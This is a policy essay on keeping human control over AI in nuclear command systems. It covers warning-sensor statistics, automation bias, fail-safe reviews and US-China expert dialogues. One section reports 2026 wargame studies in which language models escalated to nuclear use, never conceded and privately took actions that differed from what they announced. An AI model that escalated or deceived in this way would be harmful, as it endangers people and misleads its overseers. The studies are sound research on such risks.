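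To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree. They start with a fault, such as software reporting a missile that does not exist, and estimate the probability that each safeguard will fail to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this fault occurs once in ten years. Backup systems miss it one time in 100, the officer misses it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch in one of every 1,000 cases that get that far. The annual risk is

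0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million, which is well within the limit. Now suppose that the officer has come to rely on the software and misses half of the faults. The risk rises to one in two million, five times the limit. There is a human in the loop in both cases.

The safeguards may not fail independently, so the calculation is valid only if each number it multiplies is the chance that a safeguard fails when the earlier ones have failed. An officer who sees the same faulty data as the backup systems is likely to make the same mistake, so multiplying failure rates from separate tests of the officer and the backups could greatly understate the true risk. Analysts would then have to add the risks from every kind of fault they could identify before comparing a system with the limit.

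The main objection is that governments have little data on nuclear crises, and a rival could not check a government's figures. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organisational failures poorly and that measuring the risk with confidence may be impossible. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

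Saltini and Pan are right that a person's presence is little evidence of safety, but a numerical limit would be a poor replacement for human control because a government with optimistic estimates could use it to justify removing the officer. They themselves want the United States and China to build on their existing commitment. Event trees would be most useful for testing a specification such as the one above, by showing which of the officer's checks reduce the risk most and how much time each one needs.

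## Examining the technical means of keeping humans in control

A rule requiring an officer to check every warning does little good if the officer's two sources share a fault or there is no time to compare them. Experts from rival states can study these problems together without describing their own systems, because the statistics and psychology are the same in every country. The United States made a similar distinction in 1962, when it explained the principle of its coded locks but kept the engineering secret. The table applies this distinction to five topics.

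| Topic | Problem | Safeguard | What experts can share | What governments keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warning sources | Two alarms may come from a single fault | Separate sensors and software, with a person comparing them | The arithmetic, and false alarms that are already public | How well real sensors perform and where they have gaps |
| Testing on rare events | Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack | Simulated attacks and planted faults | Test methods, and results from public models | Test results from real systems |
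| Automation bias | Officers accept wrong advice from software | Training, and a duty to judge before seeing the advice | Experiments and training methods | The error rates and procedures of real crews |
| Time to decide | Checks take longer than the warning allows | Earlier detection, and forces that can survive an attack | Timelines for an imaginary country | Real timelines and launch procedures |
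| Fail-safe reviews | The people who run a system overlook its weaknesses | An independent review inside each state | Who should review, and which questions to ask | The findings |

Even general discussions can reveal sensitive information. For example, a country that explains exactly how it trains officers to doubt their software may show which mistakes the software makes, so it is usually safer to discuss an imaginary country.

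### Independent warning sources

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. Bayes' formula gives the probability that an alarm is real:

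P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm given no attack) × P(no attack)]

With these numbers, the result is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. In 100,000 days the system would produce around 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one.

Suppose a radar system with the same performance also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, both systems will give a false alarm on the same day only about one day in a million, so the probability of an attack rises to about 91%. But if both systems pass their data through the same faulty software model and fail together, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the probability stays near 1%.

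Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between, and a small overlap does a lot of damage.

| Reports from the two systems | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from the other system | about 1% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | about 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second system repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | about 50% |
| Two alarms, where it repeats 1 in 10 | about 9% |
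| Two alarms from one shared fault | about 1% |
| One alarm, while an independent system that should see the attack reports nothing | about 0.01% |

Designers can improve warnings far more by adding a second system of ordinary quality than by making the satellite system more accurate, as long as the two systems are independent. If engineers made the satellite system ten times less prone to false alarms, a single alarm would still mean only a 9% chance of attack. The last row resembles Petrov's position in 1983, when the satellites indicated missiles and the ground radar did not.

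The American rule of dual phenomenology protects against anything that confuses only one of the two kinds of sensor, but not against a fault in software that handles data from both. Such a fault occurred in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so the sources would agree. Someone had to look beyond that data to spot the error. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that an AI system merging the data would almost certainly have declared the attack real.

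One solution is to keep at least one route from a sensor to the officer that bypasses the shared software. AI could still merge the data and provide an additional assessment. Building two AI models would help less if both were trained on the same simulated attacks, because they might make the same mistakes.

The formula also needs a starting estimate of how likely an attack is, which nobody can measure. If leaders in a crisis put it at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single alarm raises the estimate to 50%. The same false alarm is far more dangerous during a confrontation. Software that took account of political tension would make this adjustment automatically, and an officer who saw only the final figure could not tell how much of it came from the sensors. Experts could agree, without disclosing any real estimates, that warning software should show the starting estimate and the sensor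 evidence separately.

### Testing on rare events

It is hard to prove that a system seldom fails. In the example, engineers who wanted to be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 1,000 would need about 3,000 consecutive days without one, or more than eight years. Confirming by observation that two systems fail together on fewer than one day in a million would take over 8,000 years. Any major change to the software would restart the count. Engineers therefore have to examine the design to establish that the two systems are independent.

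Detection is no easier to test. Developers have real readings of single launches from missile trials, but they can only simulate a mass attack.

Engineers can still plant faults, including a simulated training tape, and record when the software misses them. They can also keep AI away from tasks they cannot test. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers a use less risky if the output can be compared with a clear right answer, people have time to review it, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. By this standard, predicting where a missile will land is a reasonable job for software because trials show whether the prediction was right, while judging what an enemy intends is a poor one.

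These criteria would suit a joint paper by American and Chinese engineers because they concern types of task rather than particular systems. The engineers could also try out test methods together on public software, most obviously language models.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could write some of the summaries and options that a leader reads. Two studies from 2026 tested how such models behave in imaginary nuclear crises.

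Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then announced what they would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that model it was an accident.

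At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no time limit, and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline.

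The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The change is still a good reason to test any model under a deadline before concluding that it is cautious.

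*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the second study, was published in August and tests eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising, and in some versions added sentences that stressed the danger to that country. They gave each model all 9,514 prompts five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

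The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

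The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

Some of the inconsistency arises because the researchers ran the models with a setting that lets answers vary. A military could choose a setting that makes a model repeat its answers more reliably, but the officer would then never see how close the model had come to giving a different answer. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

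GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, with very different results. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but recommended using them in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a game has many turns. Neither is a fixed property of the model, because the tasks also differed. Payne's models were trying to win a contest, while those in the benchmark were giving a single piece of advice.

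Neither study shows how a real command system would behave. Such a system would use software with its own data and instructions, operated by trained officers who could telephone a colleague or wait for data from another sensor. A human leader would also have reason to be afraid. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The benchmark is entirely in English, has no human answers for comparison, and gives results only for the versions tested. In a small check that allowed the models to reject all the listed options, they did so in 19% of escalation answers.

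The benchmark's method is more useful for expert talks than its findings. Its scenarios and answers are public, and half of the models it tests come from Chinese developers. American and Chinese experts could write new scenarios together, test models on them in both English and Chinese, and put the same questions to retired officers from each country. The officers' answers would provide the human comparison that the benchmark lacks, without involving any military software.

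### Automation bias

Whether an officer would overrule faulty software depends on people as much as on machines, and little evidence comes from military users. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

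Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9%. These percentages are based on all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2% chance.

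Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the young civilians responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers. If warning officers respond as the cadets did, an accurate test record would help them decide how far to trust the software.

The opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, looks much more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the study counted participants as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who were already right. Still, the danger is real. Before the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the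 crew did not believe it.

The experiment is encouraging about training, but it can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI to begin with, and they took the test three years later than the civilians. They were also identifying aircraft with nothing at stake. The advice was wrong about half the time, which may be the biggest difference from nuclear warning. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is almost always right, so a warning system that had worked perfectly for ten years would be the hardest to doubt.

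The study did not test whether people notice a threat that the software has missed. This also matters, because an officer who relies on alarms may stop looking at the data when no alarm sounds.

The best remedies seem to make people check for themselves. A warning centre could require officers to record their own reading of the sensors before they see the software's, just as participants in the experiment answered before receiving advice. Adding an explanation to the software's output may not help, since some explanations increase misplaced trust. Experts could compare such methods by running the same experiment in several countries. An earlier version of the aircraft test already included adults in Chinese and Russian cities.

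### Time to decide

The warning example also shows why the minutes between the first alarm and an independent second report are among the most important in the whole process. Satellites detect a launch first, and radar detects the missiles later. After the first alarm alone, the chance that the attack is real is 1%. If a leader waits for the second report, that chance will usually be close to 91% or close to zero, depending on whether the report confirms the alarm.

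AI could leave more time for decisions about nuclear use by analysing satellite data faster. That time would be lost if commanders responded sooner, so experts should ask how much time AI saves and who gets it. They could run an exercise in which software saves an imaginary country three minutes and each team has to say how it would use them.

Some of the most effective measures involve no software, such as relying less on vulnerable silo-based missiles. American and Chinese experts have also discussed no-first-use policies and sharing data on missile launches. Shared data could help explain a test or a launch by a third country, but it would help less against a surprise attack because an attacker is unlikely to report its own missiles honestly.

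### When a government might want less control

All these safeguards depend on governments wanting people to stay in charge. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines a reason a government might not want this. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader may make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer that will launch automatically.

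Three surveys in the United Kingdom tested this idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against the invading forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

Among 800 members of the public surveyed in September 2023, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian strike 12 percentage points higher than the others did. Of those who read about it, 20% strongly opposed any British military response, compared with 11% of the others. A second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024 described the computer's role less starkly. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in support for a response was no longer statistically significant.

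The third survey, in October 2024, put both versions to 117 members of parliament. They estimated the chance of a Russian strike at about 39% in each, but their support for defying the threat was nine points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have expected the public to forgive them more readily for backing down from an automated threat.

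The results are mixed, and answering a survey is very different from facing a nuclear crisis. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real government would struggle to confirm this. The study is stronger evidence that a reckless leader might be tempted to automate than that automation would work. It also gives experts a reason to discuss accidents and threats together, because the public expected more accidents from the automated system, and that fear may help make the threat effective.

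### Can AI strengthen human control?

Supporters of AI think it can give people better information and more time to act on that information. A speaker in the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that AI tools suit almost all of NC3 except the authority to release weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes two uses outside the warning chain that would make unauthorised access harder. AI could continuously scan records of staff who work with nuclear weapons and flag signs of trouble, such as debts or security violations, for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a restricted area, for instance by the way they walk.

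The counterargument is that software can remove human judgement without anyone deciding to remove it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks on escalation among the risks analysts fear.

Both sides can be right, because they often have different uses in mind. AI strengthens human control when it adds a check or gives an officer time for one, and weakens it when it replaces a check. Even good uses need care. Most people flagged by screening software would be innocent because very few staff are dangerous, just as most alarms in the warning example are false. But in screening, a reviewer has days to look into each case, and a mistake will not start a war.

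There is still time to make these distinctions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues on uses such as cyber security for NC3. But outside experts cannot tell whether two real warning systems share software, so someone with access to classified information has to find out.

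### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States has held two, in 1990–92 and 2022–24, both independent of the organisations that run the weapons. Most recommendations of the first review remain classified, and carrying them out took several years and two presidential administrations. The first review also looked at steps the United States could take jointly with other countries.

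The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, wants every nuclear-armed state to do the same. It has taken the idea to China with the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of former officials and experts, and the Grandview Institution in Beijing, which hosts the meetings.

The first dialogue took place on 11–13 October 2024, as the second American review was nearing completion. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* records that much of the discussion was about the term "fail-safe". In American usage, a fail-safe weapon stays safe if something goes wrong. The term has no easy Chinese equivalent, so participants compared several translations. One meant roughly "safeguarding unintentional nuclear use", and another meant managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident. A government that adopted the second might review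 its emergency services without examining its warning software. The group thought a definition based on Chinese military vocabulary would be more likely to persuade political and military leaders.

Participants also suggested that retired nuclear scientists, officers and defence officials could carry out a review. Possible subjects included command systems, staff reliability, ways to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch and measures to give leaders more time.

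NTI co-chairs Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn led the American delegation to the second dialogue in October 2025. The delegation included Admiral James Ellis, a former head of STRATCOM, and Madelyn Creedon, a former senior official of the US nuclear weapons agency. According to NTI, it also met representatives of China's foreign ministry and the China Institute of Atomic Energy.

NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* explains why a fail-safe review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification. Each state examines its own weapons, keeps the findings to itself and decides what to fix. It gives up nothing in exchange for a rival's promise, so it does not need to check whether the rival has complied. This makes the idea unusually well suited to China, which discloses little about its nuclear forces. Each state also benefits if its rival holds a review, because an accidental launch by either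 country would endanger both.

A secret review does not reassure outsiders, because a government could announce one, do very little and claim credit for it. A genuine review could also fail if the reviewers were too close to the system. APLN's *Existential Need for Reducing US-China Nuclear Tensions* recommends trusted retired officials and scientists for their fresh perspective, but some of them may have helped to design the system they are reviewing. They could share the current staff's faulty assumptions and make the same mistake. A review team should therefore include some people with no past role in the system, such as software engineers with the necessary security clearance.

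Reviews also achieve little unless governments act on them. In October 2025, NTI was still planning to press the US government to implement the findings of the second American review. The organisers were still trying to persuade China to hold its first. They hoped for a joint statement from the US and China, or one from the P5, and planned a third dialogue in Beijing for around October 2026.

On 12 November 2026 NTI announced that former senior US officials and its own experts had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss the same risks, apparently in the planned third dialogue. The organisers have also supported fail-safe measures in writing. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 joint document by APLN, NTI, Grandview and the European Leadership Network, so a Chinese institution, Grandview, has publicly endorsed the idea.

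Frank O'Donnell, whose argument APLN summarises, warns that such reviews cannot replace direct talks between senior leaders. A review might stop a false alarm from reaching a president, but it would not keep two governments from misreading each other's intentions. To connect the two kinds of work, the 2025 participants proposed that unofficial experts first agree on measures both countries could take, such as giving leaders more time, and then offer them to the officials considering or carrying out a review in each capital.

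## Getting expert proposals into government

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or negotiation. Transfer is hard to observe because briefings are private, officials rarely reveal where they got an idea, and the experts who do talk about it usually have a reason to claim credit.

### How ideas reach officials

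Experts most often bring proposals to government through briefings. DefenseScoop reports that the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before the May 2024 talks in Thailand, and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoping that the Chinese side did the same. Officials can easily accept briefings because they commit nobody to anything. But briefings depend on personal contacts, which can disappear when an administration changes.

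Officials who attend a track 1.5 meeting hear the other side's objections directly instead of reading a summary. Proposals can also enter government later, when a participant takes office, as Kissinger did after Doty's meeting in Moscow. Organisers can recruit people who have recently left government and still know which offices could use a proposal.

Experts can also publish a paper just before a summit, when officials need something for their leaders to announce. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, and they were due to meet again in September. Tsinghua's CISS published a collection of essays in June. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress in Washington, offered proposals for the September talks.

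Experts can give governments an agenda as well as a policy. On a Brookings Institution podcast in July 2026, Ryan Hass called the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss. Experts who have argued about the same subjects for years could at least supply a list of topics that both sides understand the same way.

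### What helps and what gets in the way

Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. He saw that a workshop has to change how participants think and then bring that change into politics, and that conditions that help with one can hinder the other. People far from power are freer to speak and to reconsider their views than people close to it, but they have little influence when they go home. Kelman therefore preferred participants who were politically influential but held no office. Even they faced a "re-entry" problem, because colleagues who had not attended might distrust anyone who came back with new ideas about the enemy.

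*Paving the Way* (2005), by the psychologist Ronald Fisher, collects case studies of unofficial talks that came before official peace negotiations. Fisher separated changes in people's attitudes from products of the talks, such as a framework for negotiation, and asked how each reached leaders and negotiators. He chose cases in which the unofficial work seemed to have helped, so they show how these results can reach officials but provide little evidence of how often they fail to.

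Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND Corporation study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, is less encouraging. Kaye describes three stages in which participants come to understand the other side's thinking, spread ideas from the dialogue at home, and see those ideas influence policy. The dialogues Kaye studied did best at the first stage. The later stages were harder, partly because ideas developed with foreigners can look foreign to a domestic audience.

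Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organised many unofficial dialogues, thinks the transfer of their results should be planned from the start. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), he asks what the organisers want to transfer, to whom and how. For example, a negotiator might want draft wording, while a minister might only want to know whether the other side is serious.

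It is unusually difficult to know whom to brief on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction talks with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing, although China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, US officials used a meeting between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier to propose a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related security incidents. An expert who had briefed only arms control officials might have missed the department that made the offer.

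In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of CISS identifies a further obstacle, an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments hold the power to act on it. The gap is wider for nuclear command, since the companies also do not know how the command systems work.

### How to judge influence

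Four kinds of evidence can help to establish whether a dialogue influenced a government.

Dated documents can show that the experts had an idea before the government did. A publication date gives only the latest date by which the experts first shared the idea, because they may have briefed officials months earlier. A dated memo that an official is known to have received would be much better evidence.

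Officials' testimony is most useful when the official helped draft the text and gains nothing by praising the experts. Testimony from one government is weak evidence of what persuaded the other.

**Distinctive wording** that appears in both texts, such as an unusual exception or an odd phrase, would be strong evidence that the official text drew on the expert proposal. The words "human control" would not be, because many people can reach that general idea independently.

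The likely outcome without the dialogue is the hardest to establish. Establishing it means looking for other causes, such as an existing policy, advice from elsewhere or a government's own interests.

Officials can also influence what experts propose. Experts with good contacts often know what officials are about to discuss, and may recommend something that a government has already decided to do. A paper that appears just before a matching announcement could have influenced the government's decision or been influenced by it.

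### The September 2026 proposals

In the second week of September 2026, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Brookings published a pair of proposals by two members of its dialogue with Tsinghua. *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the American perspective of Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and the Chinese perspective of Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Reuters covered the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

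Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

Jiang's longer list included red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. He proposed a military hotline for AI incidents because one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might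 mistake the response for an attack. The first country could then call to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Sisson and Jiang agree that a machine should not start an attack on a nuclear command system. Sisson proposes a rule about who may order such an attack, while Jiang also covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and what happens after an incident. As Baptista and Chen describe them, neither proposal would prohibit a cyberattack on a nuclear command system if a person ordered it.

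The table compares the proposals with the summit announcements. Most of the official wording comes from *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), which quotes both governments' summaries.

| Proposal | Author | Nearest announcement | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or key infrastructure | Sisson | AI must stay under human control (Chinese summary) | Loose, with no mention of cyberattacks |
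| AI must not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons | Jiang | The same general sentence | Loose, and the leaders had agreed on this in 2024 |
| AI must not attack nuclear command systems by itself | Jiang | No specific red line | None |
| Protect energy, finance, healthcare and other infrastructure | Jiang | The two countries can jointly prevent misuse of AI (Chinese summary) | Loose, with no sectors named |
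| Define "meaningful human control" together | Jiang | No definition | None |
| Set up a military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | A communication channel for incidents (US summary) | Close, but not described as military |

The governments agreed on one term, but not the one Jiang wanted. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders would use "super intelligence". The Chinese passages that Lonergan quotes still refer to AI.

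The incident channel is the only close match, and it was also the least original proposal. In May, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) had called for crisis hotlines for AI "glitches", along with red lines and a written commitment to human authority over nuclear use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a crisis management mechanism, which they thought too ambitious for the next phase of talks. On 3 September, Xiao recommended that agencies in both countries designate emergency contact points. The announcements did not include the proposals that would have been easier to trace to Sisson and Jiang, such as the rule on who may start a cyberattack.

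There is no public testimony about whether the experts' proposals influenced the official talks. When Baptista and Chen wrote their story on 17 September, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. They report that the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, so officials may have heard some of these ideas before Brookings published them. But Hass had already remarked in July that the most pressing issues for the official talks seemed to be AI-enabled cyber threats and risks to critical infrastructure, so the experts may have written their proposals to fit an agenda they expected.

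The governments would therefore probably have announced something similar without the paper. The paper may be more useful later, if officials want to turn a general sentence about human control into rules for particular systems.

### Did experts influence the 2024 statement?

People connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have made stronger claims about the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of the dialogue laid the groundwork for the statement, but gives no evidence of how. Colin Kahl was more careful at the January 2025 event, recorded in a Brookings Institution transcript. He noted that the experts had agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions and was proud that the two presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further, attributing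 the progress to the publication of a common glossary.

Forrest's explanation does not fit the dates. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* first appeared on 30 August 2024, less than three months before the statement, when the negotiations were already well under way. The glossary might have helped near the end, but it could not have started the process. Each side also wrote its own glossary, so this was not a common one.

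The Brookings commentary of spring 2024 is better evidence, because it recorded the experts' agreement on the principle about seven months before the presidents endorsed it. But the two governments may have begun discussing the principle before the experts agreed on it.

The wording also suggests a link, because the experts' version and the Biden–Xi statement both cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American policy of 2022 is broader. The negotiators could have borrowed the narrower wording from the experts. But it is also the obvious compromise if one side will not accept the longer text, and the phrase is too ordinary to identify its source.

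Official accounts credit diplomacy for the statement. The White House summary of the meeting, reprinted in Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen*, mentions a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, values track 2 talks but does not credit them with the statement. The lack of official credit is weak evidence against the experts' influence, because governments like to be able to deny that they took advice from an unofficial meeting.

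The most important alternative explanation is that Washington already wanted the commitment. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that shortly before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told reporters the White House was interested in limiting AI in nuclear command. Another expert in the article thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two other outsiders, point out in War on the Rocks (2026) that they had also argued for the commitment. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the commitment to a year of "grinding diplomacy".

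Experts had more room to make a difference in Beijing. Sullivan recalls that Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would mean departing from Russia's position. Chinese scholars who had already examined the idea could have assured their government that it was not a trap. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that they doubted AI would have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit if unofficial talks had not first made officials on both sides comfortable with it. This account is first-hand, but the participant is anonymous and has a stake in whether the talks are seen as having mattered.

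The dialogue plausibly made it easier for China to accept a sentence that the United States already wanted. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this, such as a Chinese official's account or a dated memo to the Foreign Ministry. As with the ABM Treaty, the public record doesn't show how much the experts helped, if at all.

### What a dialogue can achieve without changing policy

A dialogue may still improve what each side knows about the other. Before the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, each team wrote memos on how it understood AI and the ways AI can fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thinks the memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If Americans believe that China does not understand the dangers of a system, they may conclude that China will deploy it quickly and that they must hurry too. Evidence that Chinese experts recognise the same failures weakens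 the argument for hurrying, if it reaches the people who decide on deployment.

Exercises can be informative even before anyone plays them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the dialogue's scenarios, found that the American and Chinese teams sometimes proposed different ones, which showed what each considered most dangerous. In the separate talks in Thailand, participants imagined that a software error caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. They quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. According to the former official who described the exercise, it convinced the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough, and the group then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

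Dialogues also train people. Xiao said in 2025 that the Chinese side had built up a group of nearly 30 experts, who held their own meetings between rounds and contributed even when they could not attend. Some of them may later advise or join an official delegation. Until then, the network's benefit is only potential, and organisers should be able to show that its members are still working on the subject.

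### Do organisers overstate their success?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of claims of influence, because organisers need money for the next round and funders like to hear that the last one had a major effect. The claims about the 2024 statement show how people can go from observing that experts and presidents agreed on the same principle to claiming that one agreement caused the other. Not everyone involved exaggerates. At the January 2025 event, Xiao claimed mutual understanding among the experts but admitted that progress had been limited. R. David Edelman says that track 2 can never claim better access than official talks and should hope to contribute better ideas.

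Confidentiality can also make a dialogue look less useful than it was. If an official quietly adopts an expert's suggestion, both may be unable to say so for years. Outsiders should therefore treat organisers' claims as leads to check, and should not take a lack of public credit as proof of failure.

Organisers could make their claims easier to check without breaking confidentiality. Before each summit, they could deposit a dated list of their proposals and the offices that had received them in a closed archive, and agree on a date for opening it. The list should include proposals that officials rejected or ignored. An evaluator chosen by neither the organiser nor the funder could then interview officials from both countries and compare the list with what their governments did.

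## Negotiating an official commitment between the United States and China

The presidents of the United States and China have jointly endorsed one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi announced in Lima in November 2024. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and set up an official dialogue on AI, but its announced terms do not mention nuclear weapons.

### An appeal, and a meeting in Geneva

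In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of its nuclear weapons and would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. He was asking for unilateral statements, like those Britain and France had already made, which would have required no negotiation.

The appeal came at a poor time. Asia Financial noted in its report that the two countries had last held nuclear talks in November 2023 and that China had since declined another meeting. The United States wanted to discuss crisis communications, tensions in space and advance notice of missile tests. China wanted the largest nuclear powers to start with a no-first-use treaty among themselves. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

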